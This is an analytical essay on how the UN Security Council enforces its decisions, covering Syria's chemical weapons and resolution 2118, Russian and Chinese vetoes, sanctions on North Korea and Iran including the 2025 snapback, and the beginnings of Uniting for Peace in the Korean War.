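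## Syria's chemical weapons: a promise to act on a breach that needed a second vote

Russia vetoed the drafts on climate change and space weapons, but in September 2013 it joined the other fourteen members in voting for a resolution on Syria's chemical weapons. The Council found a threat to the peace and promised to impose measures under Chapter VII if Syria did not comply. When investigators later reported that Syrian forces had kept using chemical weapons, Russia vetoed the measures.

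### From Ghouta to the framework

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a belt of Damascus suburbs held by rebels fighting President Bashar al-Assad. The United States put the death toll at more than 1,400. UN inspectors confirmed in September that chemical weapons had been used "on a relatively large scale", but their mandate did not let them say who had used them. Experts cited in Al Arabiya's *U.N. Resolution orders destruction of Syria chemical weapons* (2013) thought the inspectors' report gave clear signs that government forces were responsible.

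President Barack Obama threatened air strikes. Russia, Assad's main ally, had already joined China in vetoing three draft resolutions on Syria. It now proposed that Assad give up his chemical weapons instead of facing strikes. The American secretary of state, John Kerry, and the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, agreed on a plan in Geneva on 14 September. The same day, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons. The treaty's members run the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections.

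Churkin and Power (2013) sent the plan to the UN in *Letter dated 19 September 2013 from the Permanent Representatives*. It said the Council "should impose measures under Chapter VII" if Syria failed to comply. Kerry and Lavrov did not say which measures. RFE/RL reported that Kerry said the two governments would seek a resolution that could authorise military action, while The Christian Science Monitor's *US-Russia deal* described sanctions short of military action. Chapter VII covers both, so each government could sign without agreeing on which measures to impose.

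On 27 September the OPCW's Executive Council, a body of 41 member governments, set a timetable for the plan. Syria had to destroy its production equipment by 1 November and eliminate everything else in the first half of 2014. Inspectors could visit any site in the country. If the OPCW's director-general reported a delay, the Executive Council would meet within 24 hours to consider whether to tell the Security Council. That evening in New York the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 2118.

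### Reading resolution 2118

In the resolution's preamble, the Council found that the use of chemical weapons in Syria was a threat to international peace and security, and in paragraph 1 it found that their use "anywhere" was one too (UN 2013). The second finding made chemical weapons use a generic threat, like terrorism in resolution 1373. CIDOB (2024), a research institute in Barcelona, argues that this general finding created a new norm that requires collective action against any use. The finding does make it harder to argue that a future chemical attack is a purely domestic matter. But the Council did not order states to do anything about attacks outside Syria, so CIDOB claims more than the text supports.

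The Council did not name a culprit in either determination. It condemned the attack of 21 August without saying who had carried it out, which allowed Russia to vote in favour.

The Council's orders were firmer than its promise to act on a breach. It "decides" that Syria shall not use, make, keep or transfer chemical weapons, shall comply with the OPCW's decision, and shall give inspectors "immediate and unfettered access" to sites and people. It also ordered every state to stop its nationals from procuring such weapons from Syria, and demanded that non-state actors, such as rebel groups, not acquire or use them.

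The promise is in paragraph 21, where the Council "decides, in the event of non-compliance with this resolution", or of any use of chemical weapons by anyone in Syria, "to impose measures under Chapter VII". This wording is stronger than the "should impose" agreed in Geneva, and it sounds like a decision already taken.

Kerry and Lavrov described the resolution differently within minutes of the vote, according to the meeting record, the UN Security Council's *The situation in the Middle East* (2013). Kerry said that if Syria failed to comply, the Council "will impose measures". Lavrov said that the resolution did not fall under Chapter VII and did not allow "any automatic use of coercive measures". He said violations would have to be "100 per cent proved" and the response proportionate to them.

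Kerry had the better case on whether the resolution bound Syria. The Council left out the words "Acting under Chapter VII", but it determined that there was a threat to the peace, used the word "decides" and cited Article 25 in the preamble. Lavrov was right that enforcement would not be automatic.

### The steps between a breach and a penalty

Paragraph 21 does not mention an asset freeze, a trade ban, a list of people or a date. On the day after a breach, a government that wanted to obey it would have had nothing to carry out. Before any penalty took effect:

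1. Someone had to establish that Syria had broken the resolution. The OPCW would report to the Council every month, but in 2013 no body had the task of naming whoever carried out an attack.
2. Council members had to accept that finding. The resolution set no standard of proof and did not make anyone's report conclusive.
3. One of them had to draft a new resolution that specified the measures.
4. That draft needed nine votes and no veto.

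The resolution had no provision for what would happen if the process stopped at any of these steps. Under a snapback clause, by contrast, sanctions return unless the Council votes to keep them lifted.

Arguably, the Council's members had bound themselves in 2013 to vote for some kind of measure. But the Charter has no procedure for enforcing such a commitment, and Russia never had to repudiate it, because it could say that nobody had proved a breach and that the condition in paragraph 21 had therefore not been met. Laurent Fabius, the French foreign minister, had told the Council that it would itself judge Syria's commitment, which meant that Russia, Syria's ally, would be one of the judges.

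### What Syria gave up

Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients. It missed the early deadlines for shipping them out, but the last load left the country on 23 June 2014, a week before the final date. A specially equipped American ship, the *Cape Ray*, neutralised some 600 tonnes of the most dangerous material at sea that summer. Commercial plants in several countries destroyed most of the rest, and the OPCW announced in January 2016 that the destruction was complete. Inspectors also verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

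The threat of American air strikes probably did more to bring this about than paragraph 21, since Assad had agreed to join the convention before the Council voted. The Council helped by making the OPCW's timetable binding and by authorising other states to take possession of the weapons and move them, which the convention would normally forbid.

The figures cover only what Syria chose to declare, and they leave out chlorine, which states may keep for uses such as treating water but may not use as a weapon. Reports of helicopters dropping chlorine in barrels began in the spring of 2014, while the declared stockpile was still leaving the country. An OPCW fact-finding mission confirmed that toxic chemicals had been used, but it had no authority to say who was responsible. In March 2015 the Council condemned the use of chlorine in resolution 2209 and repeated its promise to impose measures under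 Chapter VII.

### The joint investigation

In August 2015 the Council unanimously adopted resolution 2235, with Russia voting in favour. The resolution created the OPCW–United Nations Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The Council also restated, again, the promise in paragraph 21.

The investigators selected nine cases for close study, and by October 2016 they had enough evidence to assign responsibility in four. They found that Syrian government forces had used chlorine at Talmenes in 2014 and at Sarmin and Qmenas in 2015, and that the jihadist group Islamic State had used mustard gas at Marea in 2015. They did not assign responsibility in the other five, which counts against the charge that they blamed the government whenever they could.

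Britain, France and the United States then drafted the measures that the Council had promised in paragraph 21. Their text would have blacklisted eleven Syrian commanders and officials and ten organisations, and banned the supply of helicopters to the Syrian armed forces. On 28 February 2017 it won the nine votes it needed, but Russia and China vetoed it. Russia said the evidence was not convincing. President Putin also called sanctions inappropriate while peace talks were under way in Geneva, an objection that did not depend on the evidence. China said the investigation was still in progress and it was too early to draw conclusions.

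Five weeks later, on 4 April, a sarin attack killed more than eighty people in Khan Shaykhun, a rebel-held town in the north-west. The United States, without the Council's authorisation, fired cruise missiles at the Syrian air base from which it believed the attacking aircraft had come.

### The dispute over Khan Shaykhun

The Joint Investigative Mechanism reported on 26 October 2017 that it was "confident" the Syrian government was responsible for the sarin. In the same report, it blamed Islamic State for a mustard attack at Um Hawsh in 2016. Syria and Russia repeatedly denied that government forces had used chemical weapons, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*.

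Russia objected that the investigators had not gone to Khan Shaykhun and had taken no samples when they visited the air base. It also objected that they relied on samples and witnesses supplied by people in territory held by armed groups, and that nobody could account for the samples at every stage between the crater and the laboratory. Russia suggested that someone had set off a bomb on the ground to incriminate Assad. It pointed out that hospitals had recorded some patients as admitted before the attack, and that the aircraft's plotted course passed about five kilometres from the town.

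Edmond Mulet, the Guatemalan diplomat who led the investigation, answered these points in the report and before the Council. He said that UN security advisers had considered a visit to the town too dangerous and that the crater had since been disturbed, so going there would have added little. Samples from the site that the Syrian government handed over also contained sarin. Laboratories found chemical markers in the sarin that matched an ingredient from Syria's former stockpile. Experts the investigators consulted thought that an aircraft could have released the bomb from five kilometres away, and that the crater fitted a bomb dropped from the air better than an explosion on the ground. The investigators had themselves reported the odd hospital times, in 57 cases. They could not tell whether the cause was staging or poor record-keeping in the chaos, but they did not think the odd times overturned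 the other evidence.

The lack of a site visit was a weakness, but the chemical evidence largely makes up for it because it did not depend only on samples from Assad's opponents. No criminal court applies Lavrov's standard of complete proof, and an investigation in the middle of a war could hardly have met it.

### How the investigation ended

The investigators' mandate was due to expire in mid-November 2017. Russia vetoed a renewal on 24 October, two days before the Khan Shaykhun report came out, arguing that members should read the report before voting. After reading it, Russia wanted the investigators to redo the case with site visits. It vetoed two more drafts in November that did not require this. The second, proposed by Japan, would have extended the mandate by only thirty days.

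| Date and draft | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2017, sanctions | 9 | 3 (China, Russia, Bolivia) | 3 | Defeated by veto |
| 12 April 2017, condemning the Khan Shaykhun attack and seeking Syrian flight records | 10 | 2 (Russia, Bolivia) | 3 | Defeated by veto |
| 24 October 2017, one-year renewal | 11 | 2 (Russia, Bolivia) | 2 | Defeated by veto |
| 16 November 2017, American draft for a one-year renewal | 11 | 2 (Russia, Bolivia) | 2 | Defeated by veto |
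| 16 November 2017, renewal on Russia's terms, tabled by Bolivia | 4 | 7 | 4 | Short of nine votes |
| 17 November 2017, thirty-day renewal | 12 | 2 (Russia, Bolivia) | 1 | Defeated by veto |
| 10 April 2018, new investigative body | 12 | 2 (Russia, Bolivia) | 1 | Defeated by veto |

China joined Russia's February veto but abstained on the other drafts Russia vetoed. On all aspects of the Syrian war, Russia vetoed 18 drafts between 2011 and 2023, and China vetoed ten of them. One of those ten, a May 2014 draft, would have referred Syria to the International Criminal Court, as Australia and Luxembourg had urged on the night resolution 2118 passed.

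The last vote in the table came three days after a chlorine attack in Douma, near Damascus. The United States again responded with air strikes, as Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026) notes, this time with Britain and France.

### Two bodies created without the Council

Governments that wanted the evidence kept and the perpetrators identified turned to bodies where Russia had no veto. On 21 December 2016 the General Assembly created the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism by 105 votes to 15, with 52 abstentions (resolution 71/248). Its staff collect and preserve evidence of the most serious crimes committed in Syria since March 2011, not only those involving chemical weapons, and prepare files for prosecutors. They cannot indict or arrest anyone, and they could not make Assad's government let them into Syria. The files are useful only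 if a court has jurisdiction over the crime, which in practice has meant national courts, mostly in Europe. Russia argued that the Assembly had no power to set up a body with prosecutorial functions, and refused to recognise the Mechanism.

After the joint investigation ended, the OPCW's members voted by 82 to 24 at a special session on 27 June 2018 to let the organisation identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. Such decisions need two-thirds of the votes cast, and this one had 77 per cent. Russia objected that only the Security Council could assign blame and that the majority was rewriting the convention without amending it. Supporters replied that finding out who had broken the ban was part of enforcing it.

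The new Investigation and Identification Team reported in April 2020 that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks on the village of Ltamenah in March 2017, two with sarin and one with chlorine. It later also attributed chlorine attacks at Saraqib and Douma to the government. In June 2026, the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported that France's ambassador had put the total at at least nine confirmed uses of chemical weapons by Assad's forces. That matches the four cases from the joint investigation plus these five.

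After the Ltamenah report, the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the sites behind the attacks. Syria did neither, and in April 2021 the full membership suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. AP (2026) reported that it was the first time the organisation had punished a member in this way.

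The OPCW could do little more on its own. Losing a vote in The Hague damaged Assad's standing somewhat, but it didn't require any government to freeze his officials' assets. Under the convention, especially grave cases go to the General Assembly and the Security Council, but Russia could still veto action in the Council. The United States and the European Union imposed their own sanctions, which bound only those under their jurisdiction.

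### After Assad

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The OPCW treats Syria's obligations under resolution 2118 as unchanged, and the new government has let its inspectors back in. They have information on more than 100 suspected sites, beyond the 26 that Assad's government declared. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* reports that the bombs match those used at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, and that the rockets are the type fired at Ghouta.

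The discovery shows that the 2014 declaration was false, and it makes a staged attack at Khan Shaykhun harder to believe. But a matching bomb does not prove who dropped a particular one, and the new rulers have an interest in showing that Assad was guilty. In the Council's June debate, Russia's delegate questioned how quickly the OPCW was assigning blame and said it had "long ago compromised itself", according to UN News' *Syria*.

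The suspension was supposed to last until Syria met all the demands made in 2020. By late May 2026 it had completed none of them, and 19 of the 26 questions about its original declaration were still open. But the members had decided in November 2025 that the Executive Council could restore Syria's rights on the basis of progress, and it did so by consensus on 9 July. Abdulghany, in *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights*, counts 67 states that sponsored the decision. A majority could thus adapt the penalty to a new government without needing the permanent members' consent.

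In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first Syrian munitions destroyed under their supervision since 2014. According to an automatic transcript of the Council's 3 September meeting, the UN's *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), Syria's ambassador said his country was preparing its first court hearing on the use of chemical weapons. He also complained that Israeli attacks had repeatedly interrupted the inspections. Russia welcomed the return of Syria's rights and blamed the OPCW for more than ten years of delay. In early November an OPCW team found what was probably more equipment for making or using chemical weapons, Asharq Al-Awsat reported that month.

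## North Korea and Iran: what happens to sanctions when the Council deadlocks

Russia vetoed the sanctions that the Council had promised over Syria, so they never took effect. But the Council had imposed sanctions on North Korea and Iran years before its permanent members fell out over those countries, and a veto could not remove them. When the Council deadlocks, existing sanctions usually continue and new ones don't begin. In 2015 the Council reversed this default for Iran, so that lifted sanctions would return if it failed to agree.

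### How inspectors' findings reach the Council

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Countries that joined the NPT without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the agency and admit its inspectors, on terms set out in a safeguards agreement. Under Article XII of the IAEA's statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the director general, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, made up of 35 member governments. The Board calls on the country to remedy the non-compliance and reports the matter to the Security Council and the General Assembly, a step known as a referral. The Board can cut off the agency's technical help to the country but cannot impose sanctions.

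No government has a veto on the Board. Members prefer consensus, but a simple majority of those voting for or against can decide a safeguards question. Russia and China can therefore be outvoted. On 9 September 2026, the Board referred Iran to the Council by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions; Russia, China and Niger voted against.

The statute requires the Board to report non-compliance, but in practice its members choose when. They found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Council the following February. They found Iran in non-compliance again on 12 June 2025, the day before Israel began bombing its nuclear facilities. Reporting Iran to the Council for that breach took another resolution, as The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* explains, and the Board passed it fifteen months after the finding.

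The Council does not have to act on a referral. Russia and China supported the February 2006 referral of Iran, and the Council imposed sanctions within the year. In 2011 the Board reported Syria over a suspected secret reactor that Israel had bombed in 2007, and the Council took no measures. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the 2026 referral "an exercise in futility", according to Gulf News' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*, because Russia and China would probably block any further pressure in New York. A majority of the Board can refer a technical finding to the Council without the permanent members' consent, but any permanent member can still veto action on it.

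### North Korea from 2006 to 2017

North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, shortly after expelling the inspectors. The IAEA Board referred it to the Council a month later, but the Council imposed no measures. On 9 October 2006 North Korea tested a nuclear device. Five days later the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1718, which determined that there was "a clear threat to international peace and security". The resolution banned the sale to North Korea of heavy weapons, luxury goods and items for nuclear and missile programmes, and ordered states to freeze the assets of people and companies involved in those programmes. It cited Article 41, making clear that it did not authorise force.

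The resolution also created a committee of all fifteen Council members to oversee the sanctions. After a second nuclear test in 2009, the Council gave the committee a panel of independent experts, who investigated and reported on violations. The sanctions had no end date, but the Council had to renew the panel's mandate every year.

North Korea kept testing, and from 2016 the Council moved from blocking parts for the weapons programmes to restricting the economy that paid for them. In three resolutions between August and December 2017, it banned North Korean exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles, told states to send North Korean workers home within two years, and capped the country's oil imports at 4 million barrels of crude and 500,000 barrels of refined products a year. All three resolutions passed unanimously, with the support of China, by far North Korea's largest trading partner.

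These were the last major sanctions the Council imposed on North Korea. China and Russia soon wanted to ease them. In December 2019 they circulated a draft resolution that would have lifted the bans on North Korea's seafood and textile exports and on its workers abroad, but they never put it to a vote. Since the sanctions had no end date, Britain, France or the United States could keep them in force by vetoing any resolution to lift them.

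### The vetoes of 2022 and 2024

In resolution 2397, the last of the 2017 resolutions, the Council decided that if North Korea tested another nuclear device or launched a missile of intercontinental range, it "will take action to restrict further" the country's petroleum imports. Like the promise in resolution 2118 on Syria's chemical weapons, this one needed a second vote to take effect. It was more specific than the Syria promise because the Council named the events that would trigger action and the product it would restrict, though not the size of the cut.

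North Korea launched an intercontinental missile in March 2022 and announced the launch. The United States drafted a resolution to reduce both caps on North Korea's oil imports by a quarter. On 26 May thirteen members voted for it, but China and Russia vetoed it. This was the first veto of sanctions on North Korea. China and Russia argued that more pressure would not bring North Korea back to negotiations.

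Russia had said in the Syria case that nobody had proved a breach. It had no such argument about the missile but vetoed the measures anyway. A better investigation or a clearer trigger would therefore not have been enough to ensure that the promise was kept. The existing caps remained because the veto blocked only the proposed cut.

On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the yearly renewal of the expert panel. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained. The panel closed at the end of April, but the sanctions and the committee continued. Russia said the sanctions were out of date and that the Council should put a time limit on them or review them regularly. Western governments replied that Russia was protecting itself, because the panel had been investigating Russian purchases of North Korean weapons for the war in Ukraine. Russia had voted to renew the panel a year earlier, before reports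 of that trade multiplied, which makes the Western explanation more convincing. Russia may have had both motives, however, because ending the panel also gave it leverage over sanctions it could not lift alone.

### Eleven states replace the panel

In October 2024 eleven governments set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to report on violations of the North Korea sanctions. The members are Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They did not ask the Council for a mandate, so Russia cannot veto the team.

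The team's first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. The team reported that North Korea sent Russia up to nine million artillery and rocket rounds and at least 100 ballistic missiles in 2024. A second report that October covered North Korean hacking and workers who earn money for the government through remote IT jobs. The team can use intelligence from its member states, and the Security Council cannot delay its reports.

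The new team lacks the old panel's standing. The panel included a Russian and a Chinese expert, so its findings were hard to dismiss as one side's case. The new team's members are all close partners of the United States, and Russia and China don't recognise its authority. The Council had also urged all states to cooperate with the panel, but it has made no such request for the team. The team still provides evidence to governments that already wanted to enforce the sanctions, but it has less influence on those that do not.

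### Sanctions on Iran without an express finding

In July 2006, five months after the first referral, the Council ordered Iran to suspend uranium enrichment, which can produce fuel for power stations or, taken further, material for bombs. Iran refused, and on 23 December the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1737, which imposed the first sanctions.

Resolution 1737 contains no express determination that Iran's programme was a threat to the peace. In the preamble, the Council expressed concern about "proliferation risks", recalled its responsibility for international peace, and said it was "Acting under Article 41 of Chapter VII". The omission was almost certainly deliberate, because the Council had made an express finding about North Korea only ten weeks earlier. Russia and China wanted to avoid wording that another government might cite to justify an attack on Iran, as the United States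 and Britain had cited old resolutions when they invaded Iraq in 2003.

Governments still treated the sanctions as binding, and the Council kept widening them until 2010, adding conventional arms, missile technology and banks. By then it had adopted six resolutions on the programme, and Russia and China had voted for all of them.

### The snapback, step by step

In July 2015 Iran reached an agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), with Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United States and the European Union. Iran accepted temporary limits on its nuclear work in exchange for sanctions relief. The Council unanimously endorsed the deal on 20 July in resolution 2231, which also lacks an express finding of a threat. Its provisions for restoring the old sanctions are known as the snapback.

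Under paragraphs 11 and 12 of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* (2015), the snapback works like this:

1. Any state in the deal notifies the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance". It doesn't need anyone else to agree.
2. Any Council member may then table a draft resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If none does so within ten days, the Council's president must.
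3. The Council votes on the draft within thirty days of the notice.
4. If the Council adopts the draft, the relief continues. If the draft falls short of nine votes or a permanent member vetoes it, the six old resolutions apply again at midnight Greenwich time after the thirtieth day.

The state that gave notice can stop the process by telling the Council within the thirty days that the issue has been resolved. The returning sanctions do not apply retroactively to contracts that companies signed while the relief was in force, provided the contracts were consistent with the deal. The Council took note of Iran's warning that it would treat any return of sanctions as grounds to stop carrying out its own commitments.

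Governments that want sanctions normally need nine votes and no veto, but under the snapback, the governments that want to keep sanctions lifted must meet those conditions. Even if fourteen members had voted to continue relief for Iran, France alone could have restored the sanctions by voting no.

The Council used the same device in Iran's favour in paragraph 16. A commission of the deal's participants reviewed proposed sales of nuclear goods to Iran, and its recommendations counted as approved unless the Council voted to reject them within five working days. A government could not block a recommended sale by vetoing its approval, because the approval needed no vote.

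### Why Russia and China accepted it

Two years earlier, Lavrov had insisted that there be no automatic use of coercive measures over Syria. Russia's vote for the snapback makes sense because the existing sanctions on Iran had no end date, so any of the three Western permanent members could keep them in force indefinitely by vetoing their removal. Russia and China wanted the sanctions lifted, partly for the sake of their own trade with Iran, but they needed Western agreement. The Western governments did not want to give up sanctions that had taken years to negotiate if Russia could then veto their return, so without a snapback there would probably have been no relief at all.

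The terms also limited what they gave up:

- The snapback could restore only sanctions that both had already voted for. They could still veto anything new.
- Each of them could give notice too, so it was not formally a Western privilege.
- It would lapse with the rest of the resolution ten years after the deal's "Adoption Day", on 18 October 2025, if nobody had used it.
- Under paragraph 27, the deal's provisions "should not be considered as setting precedents for any other State".

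These limits are in the text, but Russia's and China's motives are inferred from their bargaining position. If that inference is right, a permanent member may accept a default that works against it when the existing default is worse for it, even if it doesn't support automatic sanctions in general.

### The American attempt of 2020

President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. A year later Iran began to exceed the deal's limits. In August 2020 the United States asked the Council to extend an arms embargo on Iran that was due to expire in October. Only the Dominican Republic voted with the United States, while China and Russia voted against and eleven members abstained.

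Six days later, on 20 August, the United States gave notice of Iranian non-performance. It argued that resolution 2231 names it as a participant, and that leaving a non-binding political deal could not change its right under a Council resolution. The United Nations (2020) circulated this legal case as an official document. Thirteen of the other fourteen members, including Britain and France, objected that the United States was no longer a participant because it had left the deal.

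The Council never voted on a draft to continue the relief. Its president for August, the Indonesian ambassador, said he could not take the matter further because the members did not agree. The United States declared in September that the sanctions had returned, but the Secretary-General, António Guterres, replied he could not act while their status was uncertain. Almost every other government ignored the declaration, and the Biden administration withdrew it in February 2021.

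The American reading of "JCPOA participant State" was arguable, since the Council had not said what would happen if a participant left. Sanctions were supposed to return automatically after a valid notice, but the Council had not specified who would decide whether a notice was valid, and in practice the other members and the UN Secretariat decided.

### Europe triggers the snapback

Britain, France and Germany had never left the deal, and they gave notice on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before their right to do so expired. The IAEA estimated that Iran had by then accumulated about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. The deal's limit was 3.67 per cent, and weapons usually need about 90. Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June, and Iran had restricted inspections afterwards.

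The three governments offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed cooperation with the IAEA, accounted for its uranium and entered serious negotiations. On 9 September Iran and the agency signed an agreement in Cairo on resuming inspections. Russia called this major progress, but France said that Iran still would not reveal where the enriched uranium was.

On 19 September the Council rejected a resolution to continue the relief, with four members in favour (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia), nine against, and Guyana and South Korea abstaining, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A week later China and Russia proposed extending resolution 2231 by six months, until 18 April 2026, to give diplomacy more time. That proposal failed with the same totals, according to the United Nations' *Security Council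 Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. Slovenia's delegate said that an extension should have come with precise conditions, and Guyana's doubted that more time alone would be enough. The thirty days ran out on the evening of 27 September, New York time.

The draft resolution on sanctions relief fell five votes short of the nine it needed, so the Western powers did not have to use their vetoes to defeat it. Under the ordinary procedure, they would have had to propose new sanctions. The nine governments that opposed relief could have provided just enough votes to pass new sanctions, but Russia and China could have vetoed them, leaving Iran with no UN sanctions.

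### Did the sanctions legally return?

Russia, China and Iran deny that the snapback took place. Their simplest argument is that resolution 2231 ended on 18 October 2025 and that its expiry removed the whole nuclear issue from the Council's agenda. According to Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231*, Iran repeated this argument in a letter of 2 December 2026, in which it objected to the Secretary-General issuing another report on the resolution.

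But paragraph 9 cancels the October expiry if the old sanctions have already returned. If the European notice was valid, they returned three weeks before the expiry date. The argument from expiry therefore holds only if the notice was invalid.

China and Russia raised a procedural objection to the notice, saying that the Europeans had not completed the deal's steps for settling disputes. The Europeans answered that they had opened that process in January 2020 and had tried for years to resolve the matter. Under the deal, a complaining state is expected to describe its efforts to exhaust the process, but in resolution 2231 the Council only "encourages" the participants to use it. Britain's delegate told the Council that the resolution required only a notification from a participant.

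The other objection is that the Europeans had forfeited the right to complain. Russia called them "chronic violators" of the deal. They had failed to give Iran the trade it had expected after the American withdrawal, and in October 2023 they kept some sanctions that the deal required them to lift. China added that American pressure had "left Iran with no choice" but to reduce its compliance. Russia had used the same principle against the United States in 2020, citing the International Court's 1971 Namibia opinion, in which the judges held that a party that does not fulfil its own obligations cannot keep the rights that come with them.

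The Europeans replied that they had acted because Iran had been in breach since 2019. The text also favors them, because the Council gave the right to trigger snapback to every participant that "believes" there has been serious non-performance, and did not require that participant to have complied itself. Their argument is weaker because in 2020 they had looked beyond the fact that the text named a state and considered that state's conduct. Still, announcing that you have left an agreement is different from staying in it and being accused of breaking it. If any alleged violation were enough to forfeit the right, the accused party's friends could block almost every snapback by alleging one, which would defeat the mechanism's purpose.

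No court has ruled on the question. The UN Secretariat had declined to act on the American notice in 2020, but it treated the European one as effective and put the old sanctions list and the committee's website back online, according to the United Nations. This time, governments had an official list to apply.

### A committee without a chair and a panel without members

The snapback revived the committee created by resolution 1737, along with its panel of experts. The committee works by consensus, so China and Russia could block its work without using a veto. The fifteen members had still not agreed on a chair by September 2026. In April, China and Russia rejected all eight candidates for the panel and apparently opposed an American request to update the sanctions list, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

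China and Russia could not keep Iran off the Council's agenda, which members decide by a procedural vote that cannot be vetoed. The United States held the presidency in March 2026 and scheduled a briefing on the committee's work. China and Russia blocked the month's programme in protest, but the United States called the meeting anyway. Russia demanded a vote on the agenda and lost by eleven votes to two, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. Members voted the same way on 10 September, the day after the IAEA referral.

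A week later the United States asked the Council to extend the panel's mandate for a year. Russia and China vetoed the draft, so the revived panel ended before it had any members. Nebenzia said the proposal "did not have any legal basis" because, in his view, the sanctions did not exist. The American delegate, Jennifer Locetta, said the experts would have "shined the light" on forbidden military cooperation between Iran and its partners.

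The veto had the same effect as the one on the North Korean panel two years earlier. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026) reported that British ambassador Sarah MacIntosh compared the two vetoes and said that the sanctions "remain fully in force". Resolution 2231 had reversed the default for the sanctions, but the revived panel still needed a positive vote to continue.

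| Proposal | For | Against | Abstaining | In force afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter oil caps for North Korea, 26 May 2022 | 13 | 2 (China, Russia) | 0 | The old caps |
| Renew the North Korea panel, 28 March 2024 | 13 | 1 (Russia) | 1 | Sanctions, without a panel |
| Continue relief for Iran, 19 September 2025 | 4 | 9 | 2 | Restored sanctions, disputed by China and Russia |
| Renew the Iran panel, 17 September 2026 | 11 | 2 (China, Russia) | 2 | The same disputed sanctions, without a panel |

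In each case, the side that benefited from the status quo or from a default written in advance only had to prevent agreement. A veto is equally strong whether the default is to keep sanctions, restore them or close the body that monitors them.

### Who applies the restored sanctions?

Nobody has an independent count of the states applying the sanctions, because producing one would have been the panel's job. One measure is government requests to unfreeze Iranian assets, since a government that considered the sanctions void would not need to ask. The committee received nine such requests between late September 2025 and March 2026, according to Security Council Report (2026). France told the Council that the requests came from states in several regional groups. China and Russia wrote in response to each request that they did not consider themselves bound.

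The European Union restored the sanctions in its own law within days of the snapback. In June 2026 France read out a joint statement with seven other governments, including Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, calling on all UN members to apply them (Arab News, *Arab, Western powers sound alarm over Iran nuclear stockpile*, 2026). The G7 repeated its own commitment in November (Sputnik, *G7 Countries Call on Iran to Resume Cooperation With IAEA*, 2026). Such statements show which governments accept the obligation, but give little evidence of how thoroughly their banks and customs officers enforce it.

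Russia is the state that most clearly rejects the sanctions, though the evidence that it has broken them comes from its opponents. The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, told the General Assembly on 1 October 2026 that Russia had sent Iran fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles in late 2025. China's position matters as much because of its trade with Iran, but the sanctions cover less of that trade than they appear to. The six resolutions cover nuclear and missile goods, weapons, and the assets of listed people and companies. They don't prohibit buying Iranian oil, so a Chinese refinery that buys it may be defying American sanctions without breaking the Council's.

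Waltz also said the United States would set up an independent multinational panel to monitor the sanctions, according to The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). The team of eleven on North Korea is the obvious model. One version under discussion would include France, Germany, Britain and the United States. No such panel appears to have started work by early December.

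The return of the sanctions has not restored full inspections. Since February 2026, when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, the IAEA has carried out on-site checks only at the Bushehr nuclear power station. The four Western governments behind the referral said in November that the agency had lost track of the highly enriched uranium for about eighteen months, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*. The day before, Iran, Russia and China had declared that full inspections would have to wait until attacks and threats ended. The agency lost track of the uranium after the strikes of June 2025, before the snapback, so the sanctions did not cause the problem, but they have not given Iran enough reason to let the agency check the uranium again.

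## Korea, Suez and Ukraine: turning to the General Assembly

When a veto blocks the Security Council, governments can take the matter to the General Assembly, where no country has a veto. They created the procedure for this, called Uniting for Peace, during the Korean War, after the Soviet Union returned to the Council, which had been acting without it.

### The empty Soviet chair

In January 1950 the Soviet delegate, Yakov Malik, walked out of the Council because the Nationalist government still held China's seat, although it had lost the mainland to the Communists. He was still away when North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June. That day the Council found that the attack was a breach of the peace and called on North Korea to withdraw (resolution 82). Two days later it recommended that UN members give South Korea the help it needed "to repel the armed attack".

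That recommendation received seven votes, the minimum needed in the Council, which then had eleven members. Yugoslavia voted against it, and Egypt and India did not take part in the vote, according to *Security Council resolution 83 (1950)*. In July the Council asked governments to put their forces under American command. Sixteen countries, including the United States, sent combat troops. None of them had to, because the Council had only recommended force.

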